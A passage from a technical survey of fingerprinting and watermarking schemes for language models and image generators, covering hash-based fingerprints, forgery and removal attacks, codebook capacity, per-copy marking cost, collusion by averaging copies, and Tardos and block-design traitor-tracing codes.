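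Methods that look for traits a model already has are vulnerable to a similar trick. *SELF* (2025) demonstrates it on HuRef, a method that compares language models by their internal responses to chosen inputs. An attacker who searched for suitable inputs raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28% to 95% without changing either model. In *iSeal* (2025), the owner inserts a mark during training, and a judge rather than the claimant assigns the questions and answers used to check it.

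Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to make forgery hard without relying on a trusted third party. They use a hash function, which turns any text into a number that is always the same for that text but that nobody can steer. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Write a set of questions, for instance ten, and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
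2. For each question, compute the hash of that question together with all the questions and the whole list of answers.
3. Divide the hash by 256 and use the remainder to pick an answer from the list.
4. Train the model to give these answers.

To claim a model, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute which answers belong to which questions, so the owner cannot pass off the suspect model's outputs as the expected answers. Changing one question changes the hash for all of them, so a claimant can't adjust the pairs one at a time either.

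Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim if at least two of the ten answers match. In their measurements, unmarked models gave a particular secret answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an unmarked model has about a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of passing, while a marked model that gives each answer 90% of the time passes more than 99.99% of the time. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) re-created the method with ten questions and the same two-match rule, but had to reconstruct the answer list. Unmarked models scored 0.00, and three marked models scored between 0.70 and 0.90.

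The argument against forgery is weaker than these results. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger has at most a (1/256)ᵏ chance of guessing the answers to all k questions, which is negligible for k = 10, but their rule requires only two matches.

If a forger finds ten questions that the target model already answers with phrases from the list, each hashed answer has a 1/256 chance of matching the real one, so at least two of the ten match in about one attempt in 1,500. After a failed attempt, the forger can reorder the list, which redraws all ten answers, and try again. A computer can do this thousands of times a second.

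Requiring all ten matches would make such a search infeasible, but a properly marked model that gives each expected answer 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. A better solution may be for the owner to deposit a hash of the questions and the list with someone else before distributing any copies. The forger could then no longer search after seeing the target's answers. This again requires a third party, but that party never has to see the questions.

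Nasery and colleagues suggest using the same idea for their own prompt-answer pairs, with a hash of the prompts and a secret key determining which of the k candidates is used as each answer. With k = 3, this needs many pairs. With only ten, a forger who has found suitable prompts would have one chance in 59,049 per attempt, which is too small an obstacle.

When two parties both show valid pairs, Russinovich and colleagues attribute the model to the party whose pairs work on its earliest public version. This rule works if one party fine-tuned the other's model and added their own fingerprint. It works less well against the search described above, because answers a model gives naturally may also be present in its earliest version.

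Someone who has stolen a model may prefer to hide its fingerprint rather than forge one. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes an attack on Chain & Hash that blocks suspiciously probable answers and similar words. The attack escaped detection at least 95% of the time and reduced model quality by less than 6%.

Chain & Hash was designed for disputes over who owns a model. In a dispute with a recipient, hashed pairs can help show that the owner didn't invent them after the leak, but not which recipient's copy they went into. The owner could address this by including the recipients' names in the deposit.

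## How many recipients can a scheme serve, and how is that tested?

To serve many recipients, an owner needs enough codes that remain distinguishable when a few bits are wrong, a way to mark each new copy with little effort, and a tracing method that still identifies the right recipient among many codes. Papers tend to emphasize the number of possible codes, which is the easiest of these to increase. The figures below assume that every recipient acts alone.

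### How many usable codes are there?

The 2018 version of *DeepMarks* describes a simple method that runs out of marks quickly. Chen and colleagues hide a pattern of v numbers in the weights of each recipient's copy, and each pattern is at right angles to all the others. To trace a copy, the owner correlates its pattern with every recipient's and looks for a spike. In a test with 30 recipients, recipient 11 stood out clearly. But at most v patterns of v numbers can all be at right angles to one another, so 10,000 recipients would need patterns of 10,000 numbers. The layer that Uchida and colleagues marked has 576 averaged weights, so it could hold at most 576 such patterns.

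The main *DeepMarks* method builds every recipient's mark from the same v patterns, adding some and subtracting others. Each plus or minus sign is one bit of the recipient's code, so 31 patterns give more than two billion combinations instead of 31.

An owner can't safely use all the combinations, because some bits will be wrong when they read a code. Suppose they use 48 bits, as Fei and colleagues do, and want any two codes to differ in at least 12 places. A string with up to five wrong bits is then always closest to the right code. Around each code there are

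1 + C(48,1) + C(48,2) + … + C(48,5) = 1,925,357

strings that differ from it in five places or fewer, and no string can be that close to two codes. There are 2⁴⁸ strings, or about 281 trillion, so the codebook can have at most 2⁴⁸ / 1,925,357 ≈ 146 million codes. This is the Hamming bound.

The owner can also use the Gilbert–Varshamov bound to work out how many codes are certain to exist. Suppose the owner picks codes one at a time, each time crossing out every string that differs from the chosen code in 11 places or fewer. Each pick removes at most 31.3 billion strings, so the owner can pick at least about 9,000 codes before running out.

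| Minimum differences between codes | Wrong bits the owner can always correct | Most codes possible (Hamming) | Codes certain to exist (Gilbert–Varshamov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 146 million | 9,000 |
| 13 | 6 | 19.8 million | 2,800 |
| 15 | 7 | 3.2 million | 360 |

Fei and colleagues write that an owner could serve up to 19.8 million recipients with codes that differ in at least 12 places, but that figure is the Hamming bound for 13 differences. It is also only an upper limit, as they acknowledge, and doesn't provide a way to construct the codes. For 12 differences, a classical error-correcting code, the extended quadratic residue code of length 48, comes fairly close to their figure with 16.8 million codewords.

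Fei and colleagues use random codes with no guaranteed distance between them. Among 10,000 codes, about 5,600 pairs differ in fewer than 12 places. These pairs are rarely confused, because the wrong bits would have to fall in the places where the two codes differ. If five bits are wrong, the chance that any of the other 9,999 codes fits at least as well is about 0.007%. With a million recipients, it is about 0.7%.

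### What does each new copy cost?

Chen and colleagues fine-tune every copy separately. Each copy of the picture classifier takes 2.6% of the original training time, so 10,000 copies would take as long as about 256 full trainings. For the digit recogniser, 10,000 copies would take as long as 521 full trainings. Both networks are small. Fernandez and colleagues put the cost of training the image generator Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, so if the 2.6% carried over, each marked copy would cost about $15,000.

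Fernandez and colleagues reduce the computation needed by fine-tuning only a small part of the generator. Stable Diffusion first produces a compressed version of an image, which an image decoder then turns into a full picture. They adjust this decoder until a fixed reader (the network that reads codes from images) finds the recipient's code in its pictures. This takes 100 training steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor (GPU).

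Language models can take longer to fingerprint. According to *OML* (2024), which also uses fingerprint pairs, training 1,024 pairs into a seven-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on four GPUs. Doing this for 10,000 recipients would take almost 14 months on the same GPUs.

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, avoid separate training altogether. They work with a GAN, an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. They train it once, repeating these steps:

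1. Draw a random 128-bit code c.
2. Feed the code to a small encoder network, which computes a scale sₖ(c) for each channel k of the generator's filters.
3. Multiply the weights of each channel by its scale, so that Wᵢⱼₖ becomes sₖ(c) · Wᵢⱼₖ.
4. Generate images with the rescaled weights, and let a reader try to recover the code from them.
5. Adjust all the networks so that the images look real, the reader recovers the code, and the picture stays the same whichever code is in the weights.

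To make a copy for a new recipient, the owner needs only the first three steps, which take about five seconds. The recipient gets the rescaled generator but not the encoder or the reader. An earlier method that retrained the generator for each code took three to five days per copy.

The method depends on the reader recovering codes that were not used in training. Yu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training codes. With ten, the reader recovered those ten perfectly but got only 51% of the bits right in new codes, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on new codes rose to 75% with 1,000 training codes, 98.8% with 10,000, and 99.1% when a new code was drawn at every training step. So a scheme that serves many recipients has to be trained on many codes, even if the owner will only hand out a few dozen.

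The marks made the images slightly worse. FID, the usual measure of image quality, is a statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. It rose from 9.4 to 11.5 for faces and from 31.0 to 33.9 for cats.

Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *WOUAF*, adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning it once instead of training from scratch. They rescaled only the image decoder's weights, and making a new copy takes less than a second. The reader got about 99% of 32 bits right, and FID hardly changed (24.4 instead of 24.5). When they also rescaled the part that produces the compressed image, they could not get both readable codes and good images. The best accuracy was 89%, with an FID of 63.5.

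Fei and colleagues leave the decoder's existing weights the same for all recipients and insert a small extra module. It has two convolution layers (layers that slide filters over an image) with a scale-and-shift step between them:

output = Conv₂(γ · Conv₁(input) + β).

Two small networks convert the recipient's 48-bit code into γ and β, which are lists of 128 numbers each. After fine-tuning the decoder and these networks once, the owner can mark a new copy by filling in the 256 numbers. The module adds about 11 milliseconds to the 4.8 seconds it takes to generate an image.

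Fei and colleagues place OmniMark (2025), by several of the same researchers, among the schemes that set a few parameters from the code. They also compared their scheme with AquaLoRA (2024), which marks the part of the model that produces the compressed image. Neither scheme needs retraining for new recipients, but AquaLoRA's reader got about 95% of the bits right, against 99.6% for Fei and colleagues' scheme.

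*A Watermark-Conditioned Diffusion Model for IP Protection* (2024) points out that when only the image decoder is marked, a recipient can attack the mark by retraining the decoder on clean images. The scheme by Fei and colleagues withstood this fairly well, with more than 90% of the bits still correct after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Replacing the decoder might be an easier attack, because the rest of the model is unmarked and still works with the original decoder, which anyone can download in the case of Stable Diffusion. These schemes therefore suit owners who have never released an unmarked decoder.

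For image classifiers, Leroux, Vanassche and Simoens (*Multi-bit, Black-box Watermarking of Deep Neural Networks in Embedded Applications*) still fine-tune every copy, but very briefly. Their method is meant for models that run on phones and other devices, where each device needs its own mark. They first divide the classes into two groups, for example vehicles for 1 and animals for 0. Then they blend a picture from each group and adjust the result until the classifier scores two classes, one from each group, about equally. Thirty such pictures give 30 bits. Because the two scores are so close, a little fine-tuning is enough to move each picture into the group that the recipient's code requires.

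This took 2 seconds for a digit recogniser, 8 seconds for a classifier of small colour pictures and 47 seconds for a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for the small pictures and 2 points for ImageNet, which are large losses for adding a mark.

Tracing takes few queries because all recipients share the same 30 pictures. The owner shows them to the suspect model and reads off the code. If each of 10,000 recipients had ten separate fingerprint pairs instead, the owner might have to try 100,000 prompts.

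| Scheme | Type of model | Time per copy | Time for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small picture classifier | 2.6% of training | 256 full trainings |
| *OML* | Language model, 1,024 pairs | 1 hour on four GPUs | 417 days |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Image generator | 1 minute | 7 days |
| Leroux and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | 47 seconds | 5.4 days |
| Yu and colleagues | Image generator (GAN) | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
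| Kim and colleagues | Image generator | under 1 second | under 3 hours |

The researchers used different hardware, and the table excludes any one-off training. Even so, the computation needed per copy no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for image generators.

### Does identification hold up as the codebook grows?

Fei and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on marked copies, with up to 10,000 recipients. They generated ten images with each recipient's copy and compared the code from each image with the whole codebook. Nearly every image matched the right recipient, and almost none of the 1,000 unmarked images they tested matched anyone.

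Such a test can reveal problems that a calculation would miss, like a code that the image decoder carries badly. However, the published rates are averages over all recipients. A rate of 99.8% could mean that 20 of the 10,000 recipients have copies that the owner can never trace. Ten images per recipient should be enough to find these copies, so it would help if researchers also reported the results for the recipients with the lowest rates.

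The 1,000 unmarked images are a weaker test. At the 0.3% risk calculated earlier for 41 matching bits and 10,000 recipients, we would expect about three of them to match, and any number from one to six would be unsurprising.

The more recipients there are, the more likely an unrelated image is to match one of them by chance. If the owner keeps the threshold at 41 matching bits and has a million recipients, about 27% of unrelated images will match at least one. To keep that risk to one in a million, the owner would have to require 47 matching bits, which allows only one error. At the error rates Fei and colleagues report, and assuming that errors are independent, about 98% of unedited images would still pass, but only about 5% of cropped ones.

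Longer codes largely solve this. With 128 bits and a million recipients, the owner could accept 103 matching bits at the same risk, which leaves room for 25 errors. Longer codes are only slightly harder to read. When Kim and colleagues went from 32 to 128 bits, the accuracy of their better variant fell from 99% to 97%, which is about four wrong bits per image.

An owner who has the leaked model, and not just one image from it, can generate hundreds of images and take a majority vote on each bit, which removes most random errors.

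Fernandez and colleagues made 1,000 marked copies, generated 100 images with each, and then added codes for simulated recipients, who had no copy, until the codebook had 100,000 entries. They raised the threshold as the codebook grew, and they never named the wrong recipient. They identified the right one for 98% of unedited images, but for only 40% of images that they had cropped, brightened and compressed.

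They argue that even 40% might deter misuse, since a recipient who makes three images would be caught about 80% of the time. The 80% figure assumes the three attempts are independent, which may not be true if some copies carry their codes less well than others.

Adding codes without making copies for them is a reasonable shortcut. An image can be wrongly matched to an extra code just as it could be to a real recipient's code, so the test measures the risk of confusing one recipient with another. It can't show whether the other 99,000 copies would have worked, but 1,000 copies are a decent sample if the owner makes them all in the same way.

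Yu and colleagues state a capacity of more than 10³⁸ generators, but they tested attribution on only 100, whose images they attributed correctly. To help choose the code length, they also simulated a million codes and checked how much the most similar ones overlap, but this simulation involved no models.

The figure of 10³⁸ comes from multiplying the 128 bits by the reader's accuracy of 99.1% and raising 2 to the result. But the scheme also accepts codes with up to seven wrong bits. If the owner must always be able to correct seven errors, the Hamming bound allows at most about 3 × 10²⁷ codes, which is still far more than anyone needs.

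Kim and colleagues write that their 32-bit scheme can support more than four billion recipients, which is 2³², the number of possible strings. With that many recipients, every string would belong to someone, so a single wrong bit would point to another recipient. If each bit is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 27% of images would be traced to an innocent person. An owner who wants to correct up to two wrong bits can have at most 8.1 million recipients.

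Kim and colleagues also compared 5,000 outside images, some real and some from unmarked generators, with a database of one million codes. They found no matches at a threshold of about 30 matching bits, which is surprisingly good. With a million random 32-bit codes, an unrelated image has about a 12% chance of matching at least one code in 30 or more bits, so we would expect nearly 600 matches. Even a threshold of 31 would give about 38.

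One possible explanation is that the reader returns almost the same string for every unmarked image. Then the 5,000 images amount to only a few independent trials, and a different set of codes could have produced thousands of matches. Another problem is that about 116 pairs of recipients would share a code if the owner drew the codes at random without checking for repeats.

Leroux and colleagues calculate that their 30 bits allow 2³⁰ copies, or about a billion, although they repeated each experiment only 15 times. Their robustness tests suggest a much lower limit. Ordinary fine-tuning flipped up to three bits in the ImageNet classifier, and if every copy must remain identifiable after any three bits flip, 30 bits can distinguish at most about 237,000 copies.

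Resetting the classifier's last layer and retraining it caused errors in up to ten of the 30 bits. To guarantee that the leaker can be identified after ten errors, every pair of recipients' codes would have to differ in at least 21 bits, which is possible for at most two codes. Random codes might still work for a handful of recipients, but each additional recipient's code would have about a 5% chance of matching the damaged code at least as well as the leaker's does.

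## What can colluding recipients do, and what does theory say can be guaranteed?

If an owner makes every fingerprinted copy from one trained network, the copies differ only in their marks. Two recipients can therefore subtract one file from the other to find where the marks differ, and then alter those parts. They couldn't do this if both copies had the same watermark. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, described this weakness for software, documents, music and video.

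Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) point out in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* that one attacker could form a coalition alone by posing as two or more participants in a joint training project and receiving a different copy for each.

### How recipients can combine their copies

The simplest attack is to average the weights. Two recipients with weights w_a and w_b release

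w = αw_a + (1 − α)w_b,

usually with α = 1/2. This needs no training, no data and no knowledge of how the owner made the marks.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that works badly, but copies of one network are already almost the same. Suppose copy i has weights w₀ + dᵢ, where w₀ is common to all copies and dᵢ is the small change that carries the mark. The average of c copies is w₀ plus the average of the changes. If the changes point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 1/√c as long as one of them, so the averaged network is closer to w₀ than any single copy is. It should work well as long as small changes to the weights have small effects. Before adding a defence to their image generator, Fei and colleagues found that the parameters carrying the marks were very similar from copy to copy, and that image quality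 changed smoothly as they moved those parameters.

Recipients can also merge weights in other ways, such as taking each weight at random from one copy or the other, or keeping whichever is larger in absolute value. When Fei and colleagues tried this with two of their defended copies, the match to each colluder's code was about 75%, the same as after averaging.

Colluding recipients who run a service instead of posting a model file can use output voting. They send each question to all c of their copies and return the most common answer. This takes c times as much computing as running one copy, but the copies' weights don't have to be compatible. If only one of three copies has learnt a secret answer, that answer loses the vote. If every copy has learnt answers to the same secret questions, but the answers differ between copies, the vote returns the majority's answer to each question.

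Colluders can also try to transfer a mark. *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025) considers one recipient who generates many marked images so that another can fine-tune on them and imitate the mark. It also reports that image quality drops sharply when recipients average their copies, because of how its scheme feeds the marks into the model. Most image schemes lack this protection against averaging.

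### What averaging does to existing marks

For each of five schemes, Fei and colleagues averaged two copies, weighting them equally, and repeated this for 20 pairs of random 48-bit codes. The detection rate in the table is how often the averaged model passes a test for one particular colluder, with the threshold set so that one comparison in 10,000 gives a false positive. A lower FID means better images.

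| Scheme | FID, one copy | FID, two copies averaged | Match to each colluder | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 24.06 | 23.82 | 75.4% and 75.0% | 0.41 |
| Kim and colleagues | 23.93 | 23.65 | 76.8% and 75.2% | 0.47 |
| Personalized normalization (an earlier scheme by several of the same researchers) | 23.97 | 24.19 | 76.4% and 76.3% | 0.53 |
| *AquaLoRA* (2024) | 24.92 | 27.79 | 70.6% and 71.4% | 0.45 |
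| Fei and colleagues, without the transformation that spoils averaged models | 24.03 | 23.55 | 74.6% and 74.7% | 0.47 |

In three of the five schemes, the averaged model scored slightly better than a single copy. This fits the argument above, because averaging partly undoes the owner's changes and so moves the score toward the unmarked model's 23.26. Only AquaLoRA's images became noticeably worse.

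The match falls to 75% in four very different schemes because the figure comes from the codes and hardly depends on how the owner embeds them. Two random codes agree in about half their places. Where they agree, both copies carry the same bit, and it survives averaging. Where they disagree, the two marks cancel and the bit that the owner reads is close to a coin toss, so it matches each colluder half the time. Each colluder's match is therefore

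1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%.

In the method of Uchida and colleagues, the sign of a sum gives each bit, and the sum for the averaged model is the average of the colluders' sums. Two positive sums average to a positive one, but +s and −s cancel to zero, so small disturbances decide the sign.

*AquaLoRA* reports a direct test of merging two image-generation models, each carrying its own code, with equal weight. Where both codes had a 0, the decoder returned a 1 in 4% of cases, and where both had a 1, it returned a 1 in 97%. Where the codes differed, it returned a 1 in 53% or 47% of cases, depending on which model had the 1.

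The same reasoning explains the detection rates. If each of the 48 places matches a given colluder with probability 3/4, the average is 36 matches, with a standard deviation of three. A false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 requires at least 37 matches, which a colluder's code reaches 44% of the time. Fei and colleagues note that the owner could keep their usual threshold of 41 matches and have even fewer false positives. But a colluder's code would reach that threshold only about 6% of the time.

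Larger coalitions leave weaker traces. A simple model is that each bit follows the majority of the colluders' codes, with ties decided at random. In a coalition of odd size c, each colluder then matches with probability

1/2 + C(c − 1, (c − 1)/2) / 2ᶜ.

A coalition with an even number of members gives the same result as one with one more member. The next table compares this model with the measurements by Fei and colleagues. The last column shows how many innocent recipients out of 10,000 would match at least as well as the model predicts for a colluder.

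| Colluders | Fernandez and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Personalized normalization | Majority model | Innocent recipients who match as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 75.0% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 66.7% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 60.8% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 560 |
| 20 | 56.0% | 57.6% | 57.1% | 58.8% | 1,560 |

The model fits well, but the figures for three or more colluders are less precise than they look. Three colluders with 48 bits each give 144 comparisons, and every measured figure in that row is a multiple of 1/144. Each figure therefore probably comes from a single coalition, so differences of a few points mean little. Image quality hardly changed in these three schemes, even with 20 colluders.

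The bigger problem for the owner is that innocent recipients' codes can match the code read from an image as closely as a colluder's. With two colluders and 10,000 recipients, an average of about 3.6 innocent recipients have codes that match in at least 36 of the 48 places, and a typical colluder's code matches in 36. An owner who reads one image and names the recipient with the closest code would name an innocent person roughly a third of the time. A random 48-bit code is therefore too short to separate even two colluders from this many recipients.

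An owner who has the averaged model, not just one image from it, may be able to do better. If the coin tosses come out differently from image to image, a few hundred images would show which places are stable and which are mixed. The owner could then look for two recipients whose codes agree in all the stable places and differ in all the mixed ones. Among the 50 million possible pairs, an innocent pair would almost never fit. But the owner has to know that exactly two recipients averaged their copies about equally. Codes based on balanced block designs, like the main codebook in *DeepMarks*, also depend on the colluders averaging. The older theory of fingerprinting is instead about what the owner can guarantee whatever the colluders do.

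### What should tracing achieve?

Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, count tracing as successful if the owner accuses at least one colluder and no innocent recipient. They use separate error probabilities, ε₁ for accusing anyone innocent and ε₂ for accusing no colluder. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González call finding one colluder the "catch-one" goal and finding all of them the "catch-all" goal.

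No scheme can guarantee to catch all the colluders. Three recipients might compare copies and then release a mixture of only two, so the leaked model contains no trace of the third. If the third copy makes up 1% of the mixture, it leaves almost no trace. In the experiments by Fei and colleagues, the match to each colluder increased with that colluder's share. Catching everyone is realistic only if they all contribute similar amounts, which they have some reason to do, since an unequal mixture exposes whoever contributed most.

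Accusing an innocent recipient is usually a worse mistake than missing a guilty one. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, argue that the probability of a false accusation must be extremely small, or every accusation becomes dubious. They accept a fairly high risk of missing the colluders, since a distributor of films or songs can collect evidence over many leaks. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, give an example in which the owner misses the colluders three times out of four and so catches someone after four leaks on average. The argument for tolerating misses is less convincing for neural networks, because an owner may release only a few models and one leak of a valuable model can do most of the damage.

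### Why certainty is impossible

The usual model of collusion is Boneh and Shaw's marking assumption, under which colluders can detect and change a bit only where their codes differ. If every colluder has a 1 in some position, the leaked copy has a 1 there too. Where their codes differ, they can choose either value.

Even with this restriction on the colluders, an owner with a binary code can't trace them without some risk of error. Suppose three recipients have these codes:

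- Recipient A: 1100
- Recipient B: 1010
- Recipient C: 0110

The owner finds a leaked copy with the code 1110. A and B could have made it, because both have a 1 in the first place and a 0 in the last, and they differ in the middle two. So could A and C, or B and C. Whoever the owner accuses, the other two could have made the copy without that person.

This works for any three codes of any length if the colluders take the majority value in each place. At least two of the three recipients have that value, so every pair includes someone who can produce it. Longer codes therefore don't remove the problem. The owner has to assign the codes using secret randomness, so that the colluders don't know which string would cause confusion, and accept a small probability of error.

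Boneh and Shaw built codes that do this. In the basic version, as Blayer and Tassa describe it, the owner divides each of the n recipients' codewords into n − 1 blocks of d bits. Recipient 1 has ones in every block, recipient 2 has zeros in the first block and ones in the rest, recipient 3 has zeros in the first two, and so on until recipient n has only zeros. The owner then shuffles the bits of every codeword in the same secret order.

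Recipient 3, for example, has zeros in the second block and ones in the third, while every other recipient has the same value in both. A coalition without recipient 3 therefore can't tell which of the shuffled bits belong to which of these two blocks, so its copy should have about the same share of ones in each. If the shares clearly differ, recipient 3 must have taken part.

The drawback is the length, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of recipients. For 10,000 recipients, it is on the order of a trillion bits or more. The length of a second version by Boneh and Shaw depends mainly on the coalition size c, and grows with c⁴.

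### How Tardos codes work

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to roughly the square root of that, so that it grows with c² log(n/ε). Here n is the number of recipients and ε is the probability of accusing anyone innocent. In the original version, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. For each place i in the code, draw a secret bias pᵢ between 0 and 1. To do this, draw an angle r at random between 0 and 90 degrees, leaving out a sliver at each end, and set pᵢ = sin² r. This makes values near 0 and 1 more common than values in the middle.
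2. Give each recipient a 1 in place i with probability pᵢ, and otherwise a 0.
3. Read the string y from the leaked copy. In each place where y has a 1, add √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) to the score of every recipient who has a 1 there, and subtract √(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) from the score of every recipient who has a 0.
4. Accuse every recipient whose total score is above 20c ln(n/ε).

The scores give more weight to rarer coincidences. If pᵢ is 0.01, only about one recipient in 100 has a 1 in that place. When the leaked copy has a 1 there too, those recipients gain 9.95 points and everyone else loses 0.10. An innocent recipient gains nothing on average, because

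pᵢ√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = 0.

The biases have to vary because colluders can defeat codes made with fair coins. Suppose three colluders have such codes and, wherever their bits differ, they choose the bit that only one of them has. All three agree in a quarter of the places, and each has the chosen bit in a third of the rest. So each matches the leaked code in 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 50% of the places, no more than an innocent recipient would. With Tardos's biases, many places have a pᵢ near 0 or 1, where the colluders usually all have the same bit and can't change it.

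A rough calculation explains the c². Later versions of the scheme also score the places where y has a 0, by the mirror image of the same rule. With m places, an innocent recipient's score then typically strays from zero by about √m. A large coalition gains at least about 2m/π points in total, whatever it does, or 2m/(πc) for the average member. If innocent scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a given one exceeds √(2m ln(n/ε)) is at most ε/n. The average colluder reaches that score when

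m = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε) ≈ 4.93 c² ln(n/ε).

Laarhoven and de Weger proved that this length is enough for large coalitions, without having to assume a bell curve.

Tardos also proved a matching lower bound, so for reasonable error probabilities no other code can be shorter than his by more than a constant factor. Resisting a coalition twice as large will always require about four times as many bits.

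The owner has to choose c, the largest coalition the scheme is designed to catch, before handing out any copies. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) notes that the scheme may miss a larger coalition. But the limit on the probability of accusing an innocent recipient still holds, since Tardos proved it for coalitions of any size.

### How many bits would a model have to carry?

Suppose an owner has n = 10,000 recipients and accepts a probability of ε = 1/1,000 of accusing at least one innocent recipient. Then ln(n/ε) = ln(10,000,000) ≈ 16.1. For two colluders, Tardos's constant of 100 gives a code length of 100 × 2² × 16.1, or about 6,450 bits. The original formula rounds the logarithm up to 17, which gives 6,800 bits. Later work has reduced the constant considerably.

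| Basis | Constant | Bits for 2 colluders | For 5 | For 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos, original scheme | 100 | 6,450 | 40,300 | 645,000 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, proved for any coalition of two or more | 23.79 | 1,530 | 9,590 | 153,000 |
| Blayer and Tassa, simulations | below 8 | below 520 | below 3,230 | below 51,600 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, proved for large coalitions | 4.93 | 320 | 1,990 | 31,800 |
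| Lower limit for any scheme, large coalitions | 2 | 130 | 810 | 12,900 |

The lower limit in the last row appears in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013), which credits two earlier groups with proving it. The last row's figure for two colluders and the 320 in the row above are both extrapolated from results for large coalitions to a very small one, so neither is a guarantee.

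The 1,530-bit guarantee is very cautious because the proof makes missing the coalition as unlikely as accusing one particular innocent recipient. If the owner can accept missing the colluders half the time, Laarhoven and de Weger's constant of about 11 for a similar case would mean roughly 700 bits.

For exactly two colluders, ordinary random codes do much better than these proofs suggest. Laarhoven and de Weger's formula for the best biases against small coalitions even gives an ordinary random code in this case, with every bias at 1/2. Wherever the colluders' two codes differ, any bit they choose matches one of them. They can shift matches from one code to the other but can't reduce the total, so at least one code will match in about 75% of the places or more.

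With 200 random bits, the owner could require 141 matches before accusing a recipient. The risk of accusing anyone innocent among 10,000 recipients would then stay below 1 in 1,000, and the owner would catch at least one of the two colluders more than 99% of the time. With 48 bits and a threshold of 36 matches, the risk would stay below 1 in 1,000 only if there were no more than two innocent recipients.

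The room for a longer code depends on where the owner puts it. Fei and colleagues doubt that existing model fingerprints can hold enough bits for a tracing code. This seems right for image generators, since the longest codes that Yu, Kim and their colleagues embedded had only 128 bits. Films can hold more, as Škorić and colleagues put the reliable capacity of video at about seven bits per minute, or some 840 bits in two hours. Marks in a network's weights can be longer still. Li and colleagues report reading 1,024 bits without error from one layer, which would be enough for a code that resists two colluders but not 20.

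These lengths also depend on how well the marking assumption describes neural networks. It seems to hold fairly well for image generators, even though nobody designed the marks with it in mind. The merged model in *AquaLoRA* kept nearly all the bits that both copies shared, and Fernandez and colleagues found the same pattern. The assumption is less reliable for classifiers with secret answers. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González note that a merged classifier sometimes gives an answer that none of the colluders' copies had learnt.

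The assumption overstates colluders' power in one way, because colluders who average their weights can't choose each disputed bit separately. But it doesn't account for fine-tuning or pruning the averaged model, which can damage bits they all share. An owner therefore needs extra length beyond the figures in the table to allow for reading errors.

### What if the colluders also add noise?

*A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* (Ergun, Kilian and Kumar, 1999) shows that around √(N/log N) colluders can defeat any scheme in its model, where N is the number of values in the marked content. The colluders average their copies and then add random noise. The result applies to a wider range of schemes than the marking assumption does, because the marks don't have to be strings of bits.

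A rough calculation gives a limit of the same form. Suppose each mark shifts each of the N numbers by about δ. When c recipients average their copies, each of their marks shrinks to about δ/c. The colluders then add noise of about δ to each number, which should do about as much harm as one of the owner's marks did. When the owner compares the result with one colluder's mark across all N numbers, the signal is about √N/c times as strong as the noise. Among n innocent recipients, the strongest chance match is about √(2 ln n) times the noise. The colluders are therefore hidden once c exceeds about √(N/(2 ln n)).

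For 10,000 recipients and the layer that Uchida and colleagues marked, which has 576 averaged weights, this gives about six colluders. With a million marked weights, it gives about 230, provided the model still works well after the colluders add noise to all of them.

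## How does an anti-collusion code name the colluders, and how well has it worked?

If an owner can assume that colluders will average their copies, codes much shorter than Tardos's are enough. In an anti-collusion code, combining the codes of any small group of recipients produces a pattern unique to that group, so the owner can identify the colluders from it. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003) proposed these codes for marking media, and Chen and colleagues applied them to neural networks in *DeepMarks*.

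### The codebook

The codes come from a balanced incomplete block design, which is a set of k-item blocks chosen from v items so that every pair of items appears together in exactly one block. The owner assigns each recipient one block and turns it into a v-bit code, with a 0 at each position listed in the block and a 1 everywhere else. With v = 7 and k = 3, there are seven blocks, enough for seven recipients.

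| Recipient | Places with a 0 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

(Both versions of *DeepMarks* print recipient 4's code with a 1 in the second place. This must be a misprint, because recipients 4, 6 and 7 would then leave the same pattern as 6 and 7 alone.)

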